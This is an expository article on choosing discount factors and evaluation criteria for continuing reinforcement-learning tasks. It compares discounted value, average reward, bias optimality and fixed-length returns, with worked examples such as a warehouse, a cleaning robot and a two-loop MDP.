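# Choosing a discount factor for continuing tasks: evaluation criteria and training parameters

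## Continuing tasks, discount factors and average reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After every action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and it learns which actions bring the most reward. Most agents use a discount factor, written γ (gamma), which is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step it is delayed. People often train an agent with a discount factor that does not match the score they later judge it by.

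The usual example is MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose walkers and runners have become standard test environments, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*. Researchers commonly train these robots with γ = 0.99, which gives the agent a horizon of roughly 100 steps, and then score them on the undiscounted sum of rewards over 1,000 steps. *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (Tang, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) points out this mismatch and adds that in most applications people want the undiscounted sum.

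For one of the robots, a two-dimensional runner, the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page specifies a reward on each step equal to forward speed minus a small penalty for large motor torques. A step lasts 0.05 seconds by default, so the score covers 50 seconds of running, while the training horizon covers about five. Five seconds may well be enough here, since a stumble slows the runner almost at once, but the gap is more likely to matter in tasks where consequences arrive slowly.

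### States, policies and tasks without an end

The standard mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, an expected reward $r(s, a)$, and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action.

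Managing a warehouse's stock fits the model. The state is the stock on hand and on order, the action is the size of today's order, and customer demand is the source of randomness. The reward is the day's revenue minus purchase and storage costs. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, "order 40 units whenever stock falls below 15" is a deterministic policy.

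If a fixed policy π runs for years, then under mild conditions the share of time that the warehouse spends in each state settles to a proportion that doesn't depend on the opening stock. These proportions form the stationary state distribution, $d_\pi(s)$. It is called stationary because if today's state follows $d_\pi$ and the agent acts by π, tomorrow's state follows $d_\pi$ too. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) uses this property as the definition. A state that the policy visits a few times and then leaves for good has $d_\pi(s) = 0$.

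The warehouse is a continuing task because the agent and environment interact indefinitely, with no natural division into episodes. Naik and colleagues also list temperature control in a data centre and the routing of internet packets as continuing tasks. An episodic task is divided into separate attempts, such as plays of a video game, and the environment returns to a starting state after each one. A warehouse's customers cannot be reset in this way. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) stress in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* that nothing after the reset matters in an episodic task, whereas every reward matters in a continuing task.

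Software usually runs continuing tasks in segments, which blurs the distinction between continuing and episodic tasks. Half Cheetah has no condition that ends a run, but Gymnasium cuts it off after 1,000 steps by default. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* distinguishes such a cutoff, called a truncation, from a true termination. A terminal state has value zero because no reward can follow it. A truncated run could have earned more reward, so an algorithm that treats truncation as termination wrongly learns that no reward could follow the cutoff. Wan and colleagues built versions of five MuJoCo locomotion tasks without the time limit. A robot that falls or flips returns to a starting position and loses 10 points of reward, but the task continues. The score is the reward per step over the latest 10,000 steps.

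### Adding up the rewards

Write $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ for the rewards from now on, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ for the expected value when the agent follows policy π. The undiscounted return is the plain sum over a stated number of steps $T$:

$$G_T = r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{T-1}.$$

This works as long as $T$ is finite. Over an endless future, a policy that earns 1 a day and a policy that earns 2 a day both reach infinity, and the sum no longer tells them apart. Discounting keeps the total finite. The discounted return is $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, and its expected value from each starting state is the discounted value function:

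$$V_\gamma^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

The weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead a discounting agent takes into account.

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
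| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.000027 | about 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.37 | 0.000043 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.90 | 0.37 |

When γ is close to 1, small changes in it have large effects. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the horizon by ten and the weight of a reward 1,000 steps away by about 8,500. Rewards beyond the horizon still carry weight. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry 63 per cent of the total weight, and all later steps carry the remaining 37 per cent.

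The agent discounts each reward by its delay from the current step. At step 500 of a run, for example, the reward at step 501 has almost full weight. A short horizon therefore makes the agent undervalue the much later effects of its actions at every step, but it does not make the agent neglect the second half of the run.

The average reward, also called the reward rate, does away with the discount factor altogether:

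$$\bar r(\pi) = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\right] = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, r_\pi(s),$$

where $r_\pi(s)$ is the expected reward in state $s$ under the policy. The second form holds when the stationary distribution does not depend on the starting state. It multiplies the reward in each state by the share of time spent there. Such formulations "arise naturally in continuing tasks", in the words of *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and some researchers regard the average reward as the right criterion for them.

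An average over infinite time is blind to anything temporary. A warehouse that begins with a ruinous month and then runs perfectly has the same average reward as one that runs perfectly from the first day. The bias, or differential value, captures the difference. It is how much more total reward a policy collects from a given state than its average reward alone would predict:

$$h^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \bigl(r_t - \bar r(\pi)\bigr) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

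Consider an example adapted from Naik's (2024) lecture *Demystifying Discounting*, in which a process moves from A to B to C and back to A forever. Leaving A gives a reward of 3 and the other two moves give 0, so the average reward is 1. Starting at A, the running total of reward minus average is 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0 and so on. This total never converges, and in cyclic cases like this one the bias is its long-run mean, which is 1 for A. The same calculation gives −1 for B and 0 for C. The span of a function is its largest value over states minus its smallest, so the span of this bias is 2.

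The discounted value contains both quantities. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, trace the following expansion to a 1962 paper by the mathematician David Blackwell:

$$V_\gamma^\pi(s) = \frac{\bar r(\pi)}{1-\gamma} + h^\pi(s) + e_\gamma(s),$$

with an error $e_\gamma(s)$ that vanishes as γ approaches 1. In the loop at γ = 0.9, the discounted values of A, B and C are 11.07, 8.97 and 9.96: a common part of 10, plus the bias, plus a small error. At γ = 0.99 they are 101.01, 99.00 and 100.00. The common part has grown tenfold while the differences between states have barely moved.

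The first term also explains why discounting with a large enough γ can lead to a policy with the highest average reward. A policy is discounted-optimal for a given γ if no other policy has a higher value in any state. It is Blackwell-optimal if it stays discounted-optimal for every γ close enough to 1, and every finite MDP has such a policy. The Blackwell discount factor of a finite MDP is the threshold above which every discounted-optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal, and so average-reward optimal. It depends on the MDP's transition probabilities and rewards, which a learning agent does not know beforehand.

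### Two jobs for one symbol

A discount factor can be a property of the task or a setting of the algorithm. Dewanto and Gallagher call these inherent and artificial discounting. Using the same letter for both causes much confusion.

Time preference is one source of inherent discounting. Money next year is worth less than money today, and a discount factor γ corresponds to an interest rate of $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ per step. The other source is a chance that the task stops. Suppose an outside event, such as an engine failure, ends the task with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step. A reward $t$ steps ahead arrives only if the task survives $t$ steps, which happens with probability $\gamma^t$. The expected undiscounted sum of rewards until the task stops then equals the discounted value, and the expected length of the run is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is also the effective horizon.

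*On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) extends this idea by replacing the stop with a random reset to the starting state. The long-run average reward of the process with resets is $(1-\gamma)$ times the discounted value from the start, so an average-reward problem can stand in for a discounted one. The survival interpretation assumes that the risk of ending is the same at every step, whatever the agent does. This assumption fails for a robot that falls over because of its own clumsy step, and Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a constant γ may then describe the ending inaccurately.

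Artificial discounting has no such basis in the task. The designer adds γ to keep the sum finite or to make learning easier, so γ is part of the solution method. This practice is routine in software libraries. skrl's documentation page *Soft Actor-Critic (SAC)*, which describes a common algorithm for robot control, lists a default discount factor of 0.99, set before any user has specified a task. The developers of another library, Stable-Baselines3, record that they lowered the default γ for the MuJoCo swimmer "for more consistent results", not because they had decided that the swimmer's future rewards mattered less.

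The evaluation discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, is part of the evaluation criterion, the quantity by which people judge a finished or running agent. Many criteria don't include one. The training discount factor, $\gamma$, is used inside the learning or planning algorithm, and some papers call it the guidance discount factor. For the MuJoCo robots, the criterion is the undiscounted return over 1,000 steps, so there is no $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, and $\gamma$ is 0.99.

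The warehouse can have different discount factors for evaluation and training. Suppose its owner discounts profits at 5 per cent a year and the agent places one order a day. Then $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ is about 0.99987, with an effective horizon of about 7,500 days, or twenty years. If an engineer trains the agent with the usual 0.99, its horizon is 100 days, and a dollar of profit a year from now counts as less than three cents today, far less than the owner's 5 per cent rate implies. The agent may still learn a good policy if orders pay off or fail within weeks. If they take longer, the short training horizon causes myopia, which means that later consequences get too little weight for the evaluation criterion.

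The obvious remedy is to raise γ until the two agree. For a run of $T$ steps, Tang and colleagues suggest $1 - 1/T$ as the smallest factor that comes reasonably close to the undiscounted return. With $T = 1{,}000$ this is 0.999, which leaves the last reward of the run with more than a third of its weight. They also report that simply training with such a high factor rarely works well, partly because the learning signal becomes noisier.

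### Where the training factor enters the algorithm

An algorithm that manages a warehouse with one product can store what it learns in a table with a number for every state. With 1,000 products and 50 stock levels each, the table would need $50^{1000}$ entries. Function approximation replaces the table with fewer adjustable parameters than there are states, such as the weights of a neural network. A correction in one state then also shifts the estimates for similar states. Large problems depend on this sharing, but it also means that the agent can no longer represent every possible policy.

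Value-based methods learn how good each action is and then pick the best. Their central quantity is the action value $Q_\gamma(s, a)$, the expected discounted return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Q-learning, the best-known method of this family, corrects its estimate after every step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right].$$

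The step size α sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose the current estimate is 49, the reward is 1, the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 50, γ is 0.99 and α is 0.1. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5, so the estimate rises by a tenth of the difference, to 49.15. The update applies γ only once, to the next state's value, but that value already includes a discounted estimate of the state after it, so a reward $k$ steps further on has weight $\gamma^k$. The agent acts greedily, choosing the action with the highest $Q$, so changing γ can change its choice. DQN, one of the five algorithms that Wan and colleagues tested, is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table.

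Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy $\pi_\theta$, which has adjustable parameters θ, is the actor. A second component, the critic, estimates discounted values, either $Q_\gamma$ itself or the advantage $Q_\gamma(s,a) - V_\gamma(s)$, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. The actor then shifts θ so that actions with high estimates become more probable. The other four algorithms in Wan and colleagues' tests (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO) all pair an actor with a critic, though the details of the update differ. For the discounted value from a starting state, the exact direction of improvement is

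$$\nabla_\theta V_\gamma^{\pi_\theta}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, Q_\gamma^{\pi_\theta}(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The last factor is the change in θ that makes action $a_t$ more likely, and the critic's estimate scales it. γ appears twice in this gradient. Inside $Q_\gamma$, it sets how much later rewards count in the critic's estimate, and in the weight $\gamma^t$, it sets how much the agent learns from step $t$ of a run. At γ = 0.99, experience from step 500 would count for less than 1 per cent as much as experience from step 0. Tang and colleagues note that practical implementations usually drop the weight $\gamma^t$ and keep the discounted critic, so the update that most practitioners run only approximates this gradient.

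## Which criterion measures success in a continuing task

An algorithm's update rule fixes how the agent learns, but people still have to decide how to judge the policy that comes out. For a continuing task there are four main candidates:

- the discounted value from the start state, $V_\gamma^\pi(s_0)$, or its average over several possible start states
- the discounted value averaged over the states that the policy visits, $\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,V_\gamma^\pi(s)$
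- the average reward, $\bar r(\pi)$
- the undiscounted return $G_T$ over a fixed number of steps.

A small example shows that the criteria can disagree. A cleaning robot switches between a carpeted room and a tiled room at every step. Vacuuming earns 10 on carpet and nothing on tile, while mopping earns 9.5 on tile and nothing on carpet. The robot's sensors give the same reading in both rooms, so it has to behave the same way in both. It starts in the tiled room, and γ is 0.9.

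| Criterion | Always vacuum | Always mop | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted value from the start state | 47.4 | 50.0 | mop |
| Discounted value averaged over visited states | 50.0 | 47.5 | vacuum |
| Average reward | 5 | 4.75 | vacuum |
| Undiscounted return over 1,000 steps | 5,000 | 4,750 | vacuum |

In the long run, vacuuming earns a quarter of a point more per step than mopping, but a robot that starts on tile has to wait one step for its first vacuuming reward. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the next step is worth 9 now, less than the 9.5 that mopping earns at once. The start-state value is therefore higher for mopping.

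### Comparing policies state by state

Naik and colleagues object to discounting in continuing tasks on more basic grounds. They argue that an optimisation problem needs a set of permitted solutions and an objective function that gives each solution a number. In an episodic task, the obvious objective is the sum of rewards in an episode. The usual definition of discounted optimality for a continuing task does not give each policy a single number. It calls a policy optimal if, in every state, its discounted value is at least as high as that of every other policy.

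"At least as high in every state" gives only a partial order, which means that some pairs of policies have no ranking. The cleaning robot's two policies are such a pair:

| Policy | Value in the carpeted room | Value in the tiled room |
|---|---|---|
| Always vacuum | 52.6 | 47.4 |
| Always mop | 45.0 | 50.0 |

If the agent can store a separate action for each state in a table, such pairs cause no problem. Naik and colleagues cite a 1959 proof by Richard Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus that some policy then has the highest value in every state. In this example, that policy vacuums on carpet and mops on tile, and its value is above 97 in either room.

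Function approximation removes this guarantee. The robot cannot tell the rooms apart, so it cannot represent the ideal policy. It can only vacuum with the same probability $p$ in both rooms and mop otherwise. The policy's value is then $45 + 7.6p$ on carpet and $50 - 2.6p$ on tile. Increasing $p$ raises the value on carpet but lowers it on tile, so no value of $p$ is best in both rooms. The best representable policy is therefore undefined until someone decides how much weight each room gets.

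From this, Naik and colleagues conclude that discounted reinforcement learning, as usually defined, is not an optimisation problem and is incompatible with function approximation in continuing tasks. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, repeat the argument to justify developing average-reward methods for continuing tasks such as autonomous monitoring and industrial process control.

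The conflict between the two rooms disappears when γ is above 0.95. Vacuuming then has the higher value in both rooms, because its higher average reward outweighs the difference in bias. Naik and colleagues accept in principle that a high enough γ removes such conflicts, but argue that no one knows beforehand how high it must be and that most algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1.

### Weighting the start state

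The partial order has a simple repair, which is to fix a weight $\mu(s)$ for each state in advance and combine the values into one number:

$$J_\mu(\pi) = \sum_s \mu(s)\, V_\gamma^\pi(s).$$

This formula can rank any two policies. Mopping ranks higher if all the weight is on the tiled room, and vacuuming ranks higher if it is all on the carpeted room. Dewanto and Gallagher give this formula, with μ as the distribution of start states, as the objective of discounted policy-gradient methods. Maximising it is a proper optimisation problem, with or without function approximation. The title of Naik and colleagues' paper is therefore accurate for the "better in every state" definition, but too strong for discounted reinforcement learning in general.

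Naik and colleagues consider this repair but object that an agent in a continuing task may never return to its start states, and that the states it meets later may look nothing like them. They call it "nonsensical" to ask such an agent to maximise short-term reward in those early states. Dewanto and Gallagher add that the resulting policy may be optimal for one distribution of start states but not for another.

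It is easy to calculate how little of a long run the start-state value covers. The first $n$ steps carry a share $1-\gamma^n$ of the total weight, so they carry 99 per cent when

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln \gamma}.$$

At γ = 0.99, 99 per cent of the weight falls on about the first 458 steps. That is 23 seconds for the simulated runner Half Cheetah and 15 months for a warehouse that places one order a day. If the warehouse runs for twenty years, the remaining 18 years and nine months account for 1 per cent of the score. Even at γ = 0.999, the first 4,600 steps carry 99 per cent of the weight.

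A learning agent does not neglect the later years in this way, because it discounts afresh from its current state at every step, whereas people compute the score only once, from the opening state.

The weights could also come from somewhere other than the start states. For example, the owner of a hospital's backup generator may want to weight power cuts heavily even though they are rare. Naik and colleagues allow that such weights could be useful in some applications, but point out that the designer is then judging the agent on a different MDP, one with the same transitions and a new distribution of starting states. The designer also has to tell the agent the weights, since it cannot observe them in the environment.

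### Weighting states by how often the policy visits them

A less arbitrary choice is to weight each state by the share of time that the policy spends there, $d_\pi(s)$. The discount factor then drops out of the comparison. To see this, start from the Bellman equation, which splits a state's value into the reward now and the discounted value of the next state:

$$V_\gamma^\pi(s) = r_\pi(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s' \mid s)\, V_\gamma^\pi(s').$$

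Here $P_\pi(s' \mid s)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under the policy. Multiply both sides by $d_\pi(s)$ and add up over all states:

$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\, V_\gamma^\pi(s) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, r_\pi(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Bigl[\sum_s d_\pi(s)\, P_\pi(s' \mid s)\Bigr] V_\gamma^\pi(s').$$

The first sum on the right is the average reward. The expression in square brackets is the probability of being in $s'$ one step after a state drawn from $d_\pi$, and because $d_\pi$ is stationary, this is just $d_\pi(s')$. The last sum is therefore the same weighted average that stands on the left. If $J(\pi)$ denotes that average, the equation reads $J(\pi) = \bar r(\pi) + \gamma J(\pi)$, and so

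$$J(\pi) = \frac{\bar r(\pi)}{1-\gamma}.$$

The identity holds for the cleaning robot. The robot spends half its time in each room, so the vacuuming policy scores (52.6 + 47.4)/2 = 50, which equals 5/(1 − 0.9). Dewanto and Gallagher trace the identity to a 1994 paper by Satinder Singh and colleagues, and Sutton and Barto (2018) prove it in section 10.4 of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*.

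Intuitively, someone who looks in on a long run at a random moment expects the reward $\bar r(\pi)$ on that step and on every later one, so discounting only multiplies $\bar r(\pi)$ by the sum of the weights. Naik and colleagues note that the same holds for any other weights that depend on delay, provided their sum is finite. The weights in hyperbolic discounting, such as $1/(1+kt)$ for a delay of $t$ steps, have an infinite sum.

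The second criterion on the list is the average reward multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$. This factor is the same for every policy, so changing γ rescales all the scores without changing their order, even at γ = 0, where the value of a state is its immediate reward.

### Why Q-learning still depends on the discount factor

Despite the identity, γ matters in training because it can determine whether ordinary Q-learning maximises average reward. In the warehouse, an order costs money today and brings in revenue later. At γ = 0, the action with the highest value is therefore always to order nothing. Q-learning learns this policy, the shelves empty, and the warehouse then earns nothing.

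The weighted average reflects the loss because a policy that never orders spends nearly all its time with empty shelves, so $d_\pi$ gives those states most of the weight. Q-learning instead picks the action with the highest discounted value in each state. Beyond the horizon set by γ, it doesn't account for how that choice changes the share of time the agent spends in good and bad states. Naik and colleagues make the same point with a small MDP in which the agent chooses between a small reward now and a larger one several steps later.

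An algorithm could in principle maximise $J(\pi)$ itself, including the policy's effect on $d_\pi$. Naik and colleagues observe that γ really would be a tuning parameter for such an algorithm, with no influence on the goal.

### Where average reward falls short

Average reward gives a total order over policies under mild conditions, needs no discount factor, and weights every part of an endless run equally. Its weaknesses, like these strengths, come from the infinite length of the run.

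Naik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward*, describes a Mars rover that hits a rock, damages a sensor and has to use the damaged sensor on every later trip. Suppose an intact rover earns 2 a day, a damaged one earns 1, and every policy eventually damages the sensor. Careful driving keeps the sensor intact for ten years on average, and reckless driving for ten days. Both policies have an average reward of 1, because the rover is intact for only a finite time and then stays damaged forever.

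Dewanto and Gallagher describe an extreme case in which every policy has an average reward of 0. It arises when theorists model an episodic task as an endless one, as they often do, by adding a final state that the agent never leaves and where it earns 0. A chess program that wins all its games then scores the same as one that loses them all. Connecting the end of each episode to the start of the next fixes this, because the average then covers repeated play. On two small episodic tasks, they found that average-reward Q-learning with this connection reached the same final performance as total-reward Q-learning without it, but sooner.

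Bias optimality is a more general refinement. It keeps only the policies with the highest average reward and, among these, prefers the one with the highest bias in every state. For the rover, each intact day earns 1 more than the average, so the bias of the intact state is about 3,650 under careful driving and 10 under reckless driving, and bias optimality selects careful driving.

Bias optimality is one level in a series of criteria that Arthur Veinott introduced in 1969 and that Dewanto and Gallagher recommend as a goal for reinforcement learning. A policy π is $n$-discount optimal if, for every other policy π′ and every state,

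$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1} \frac{V_\gamma^{\pi}(s) - V_\gamma^{\pi'}(s)}{(1-\gamma)^n} \ge 0.$$

Setting $n = -1$ gives average-reward optimality, and $n = 0$ gives bias optimality. Higher values of $n$ break the ties that remain. Suppose one policy collects 2 immediately, another collects 1 now and 1 on the next step, and neither earns anything afterwards. Their average and total rewards are equal. Their discounted values differ by $2 - (1+\gamma) = 1-\gamma$. Dividing this by $(1-\gamma)^1$ gives 1, so the criterion with $n = 1$ selects the policy that collects 2 immediately. A high enough $n$ gives Blackwell optimality.

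Bias optimality, though, always puts a higher average reward ahead of avoiding early losses. A policy that loses 10,000 points at the start and then gains a thousandth of a point more per day still ranks above one without the loss. The extra reward would take 10 million days, or about 27,000 years, to make up for the loss.

Average reward can also depend on where the agent starts. Suppose a robot works in a building with two wings and cannot cross between them. One policy earns 1 per step in the east wing and 5 in the west wing, while another earns 3 in both. If the robot can represent only these two policies, neither is better from every start, so average reward gives the same kind of partial order that Naik and colleagues found in discounting. Their case for average reward assumes that the long-run pattern of states does not depend on the start. When this assumption fails, people who use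 average reward have to choose weights for the start states too.

Theorists usually rule such cases out by assumption. One common assumption is that the MDP is communicating, meaning the agent can reach every state from every other state under some policy. Kazemi and colleagues report that model-free average-reward algorithms typically need this assumption in order to converge. The unichain assumption instead requires that every policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, note that checking whether an MDP is unichain is NP-hard even with full knowledge of the MDP, so no known method is fast on all large problems.

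Finally, the average reward can jump when the policy changes only slightly. Take a machine that earns 1 per step while it works and nothing after a breakdown, which no one can repair:

| Risk of breakdown per step | Average reward | Discounted value at γ = 0.99 | Undiscounted return over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 99.0 | 952 |

Any risk above zero reduces the average reward to 0. Grand-Clément and Petrik warn that such jumps in the average reward can make gradient-based methods inefficient, because these methods improve a policy through small changes. The jumps cannot occur if every policy settles into a single set of recurring states.

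An average of 0 is the right score for a machine that must work forever, but an absurd one for a machine that its owner will scrap after 1,000 steps. Average reward thus treats irreversible damage in opposite ways, depending on whether the agent can avoid it altogether. If it can, average reward penalises the slightest risk of damage as heavily as certain failure. If the damage is bound to happen, the average is the same whether it happens tomorrow or in ten years.

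### Scoring a run of fixed length

Most experiments use the fourth criterion. According to Dewanto and Gallagher, researchers typically report the average return over the last several runs of training, each with a fixed maximum length. They argue that this measure is closer to average reward than to discounted value. It would estimate the discounted value if each run instead stopped at random with probability $1-\gamma$ per step.

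The exact relation between the fixed-length return and the average reward follows from the definition of bias. A state's bias is its expected reward minus the average reward, plus the expected bias of the next state. Applying this rule $T$ times gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G_T \mid s_0 = s] = T\,\bar r(\pi) + h^\pi(s) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[h^\pi(s_T) \mid s_0 = s].$$

The return per step over $T$ steps therefore differs from the average reward by at most the span of the bias divided by $T$. For the vacuuming robot, the bias is 2.5 on carpet and −2.5 on tile, so its span is 5. Over 1,000 steps, the return per step is within 0.005 of the average reward.

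The term $h^\pi(s)$ includes the early gains and losses that average reward ignores, and $T$ determines how much they matter relative to the long-run rate. Over 1,000 days, the policy that starts by losing 10,000 points recovers only 1 of them, so it is clearly worse. This makes the fixed-length return a sensible criterion for a system with a known service life.

Choosing $T$ is harder without a natural service life, because a short run can give the wrong ranking. If the cleaning robot starts on tile, mopping leads 9.5 to 0 after one step and is ahead at every odd-numbered step until step 39, when both policies have earned 190. Vacuuming is ahead from step 40 onwards.

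The last term, $-\mathbb{E}_\pi[h^\pi(s_T)]$, creates another problem because the score does not include the value of the condition in which the agent leaves the environment. A warehouse agent that knows its score covers exactly 365 days can gain by letting the stock run out in the last week. Dewanto and Gallagher note that the best policy in a finite-length problem generally depends on the number of steps left. Their example is a basketball shot from beyond half court, which makes sense only in the final seconds. An agent that cannot observe the time is less able to exploit the end of the run, and a large $T$ makes the gain small relative to the total.

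### When discounting belongs in the criterion

Average reward is the wrong criterion if the people who judge the agent have their own reason to prefer early rewards, because $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ is then part of what they want. The objections to a discounted score assume that they have no such reason, but the warehouse owner, who discounts profits at 5 per cent a year, does. A policy that loses money for fifty years and then earns slightly more than its rivals for ever would have the best average reward, but at the owner's rate, everything after the fiftieth year carries less than 9 per cent of the weight.

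The complaint about relevance is also much weaker here, because the owner does start from today's stock and the early years do matter more to her. The start-state value then provides a total order with justified weights. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, 99 per cent of the weight falls on the first 94 years, compared with the first 15 months at a daily γ of 0.99.

A constant risk that the task will end justifies the same score, provided the agent cannot influence that risk. Dewanto and Gallagher mention someone shutting down a robot, a living organism dying, and new regulations or changing tastes putting an end to a business.

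These justifications work only if γ matches a real rate. For daily decisions, γ = 0.99 corresponds to an interest rate of about 3,800 per cent a year, or to a warehouse that will close in 100 days on average. No ordinary business discounts money that steeply or expects to close that soon, so its daily factor of 0.99 is a training parameter and does not belong in the score.

### Whether rational preferences require a fixed discount factor

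Another possible defence of discounting is that any agent with consistent preferences must discount at a fixed rate. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, tests this idea with seven axioms about preferences over prospects, where a prospect is a state together with the policy the agent will follow from there.

Four of the axioms come from standard expected-utility theory, which describes consistent choice between gambles. The other three deal with behaviour over time:

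- Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: two policies that lead to exactly the same course of events from a state are equally good there.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks its plans for later steps in the same way just before and just after it takes the present action.
- Horizon continuity: following policy A for $n$ steps and then policy B becomes as good as following A for ever, as $n$ grows.

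Dynamic consistency does most of the work in the proof. The agent's utility before an action and its expected utility after the action have to rank all later plans identically. In expected-utility theory, two utility scales with the same ranking can differ only by a constant and a positive multiplier. For a state $s$, an action $a$ and a later plan Π, this gives

$$U(s, a, \Pi) = R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[U(s', \Pi)\bigr].$$

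The constant $R(s,a)$ acts as a reward and the multiplier $\Gamma(s,a)$ as a discount factor. A fixed γ below 1 satisfies all seven axioms, but the axioms also allow the multiplier to vary across states and actions. It can even exceed 1 for some of them, as long as discounting prevails in the long run.

Pitis illustrates this with someone who walks along a cliff for ever on a low, middle or high path and can jump down one level at a time but never climb. The utility of staying on the low path for ever is 100, on the high path 50 and on the middle path 0. Four other options begin on the upper paths:

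| Option | Utility |
|---|---|
| From the middle path, jump down at once | 80 |
| Stay on the middle path for one step, then jump down | 70 |
| From the high path, jump down twice in a row | 70 |
| Stay on the high path for one step, then jump down twice | 60 |

With a fixed γ, these four utilities determine the rewards: $70 - 80\gamma$ for one step on the middle path and $60 - 70\gamma$ for one step on the high path. The value of staying on a path for ever is its reward divided by $1-\gamma$, so the middle path is always worth exactly 10 points more than the high path, when it should be worth 50 points less. At γ = 0.9, for example, the two values are −20 and −30. No fixed γ can reproduce the stated preferences with these three states. Pitis reproduces them with variable multipliers, using 0.5 for staying high, 0.875 for staying in the middle and 0.9 for everything else.

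The axioms don't support average reward either. If an agent follows policy A for any finite number of steps and then switches to policy B forever, its average reward is B's. This violates horizon continuity, so anyone who defends average reward has to reject that axiom. Pitis presents the axiom as a mild form of impatience, which makes outcomes in finite time matter.

Fixed discounting does keep one important property. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1 there is exactly one reward function that makes the optimal discounted values equal to the utilities of the best policy. It is

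$$R(s,a) = U^*(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[U^*(s')\bigr],$$

where $U^*$ is the utility under that best policy. A designer could therefore describe the best behaviour with any fixed γ, although writing down the rewards requires knowing $U^*$ in advance. The match is guaranteed only for the best policy. Inferior policies can still come out in the wrong order, as the middle and high paths do. An agent with function approximation usually cannot represent the best policy and has to choose among inferior ones, so a reward function that is right about the best policy can still lead it to the wrong choice.

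## How a short training horizon changes the best policy

The two-choice problem of Naik and colleagues shows exactly how low a training discount factor must be to favour the wrong policy. An agent in a central state chooses left or right. Either choice commits it to a five-step loop back to the central state, where it chooses again. The left loop gives a reward of 1 on its first step, the right loop gives a reward of 2 on its fifth, and all other rewards are zero. The average reward per step is therefore 0.2 for always going left and 0.4 for always going right.

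With discounting, one lap is worth 1 on the left and $2\gamma^4$ on the right, because the reward of 2 arrives four steps after the first. Each new lap starts five steps later than the one before, so repeating the laps forever multiplies both amounts by the same factor:

$$V_\gamma^{\text{left}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^5}, \qquad V_\gamma^{\text{right}} = \frac{2\gamma^4}{1-\gamma^5}.$$

Going right is better when $\gamma^4$ exceeds 1/2, which means when γ exceeds about 0.841.

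| γ | Value of always going left | Value of always going right | Discounted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.49 | 1.22 | left |
| 0.9 | 2.44 | 3.20 | right |
| 0.99 | 20.4 | 39.2 | right |

An agent trained with γ = 0.8 goes left forever and earns half of what it could. More data would not help, because always going left is the best policy for the objective it trains on.

The usual γ = 0.99 is comfortably high enough for loops of five steps, but the threshold rises with the length of the loops:

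| Steps in each loop | Threshold for γ | Effective horizon at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.841 | 6 steps |
| 100 | 0.9930 | 143 steps |
| 1,000 | 0.9993 | 1,442 steps |

At γ = 0.99, the agent starts to choose wrongly once the loops reach 70 steps. With loops of 1,000 steps, the reward of 2 at the end of the right loop is worth less than 0.0001 at the start, while going left is worth 1. Even with γ = 0.999, the smallest factor that Tang and colleagues suggest for runs of 1,000 steps, the delayed reward is worth only 0.74.

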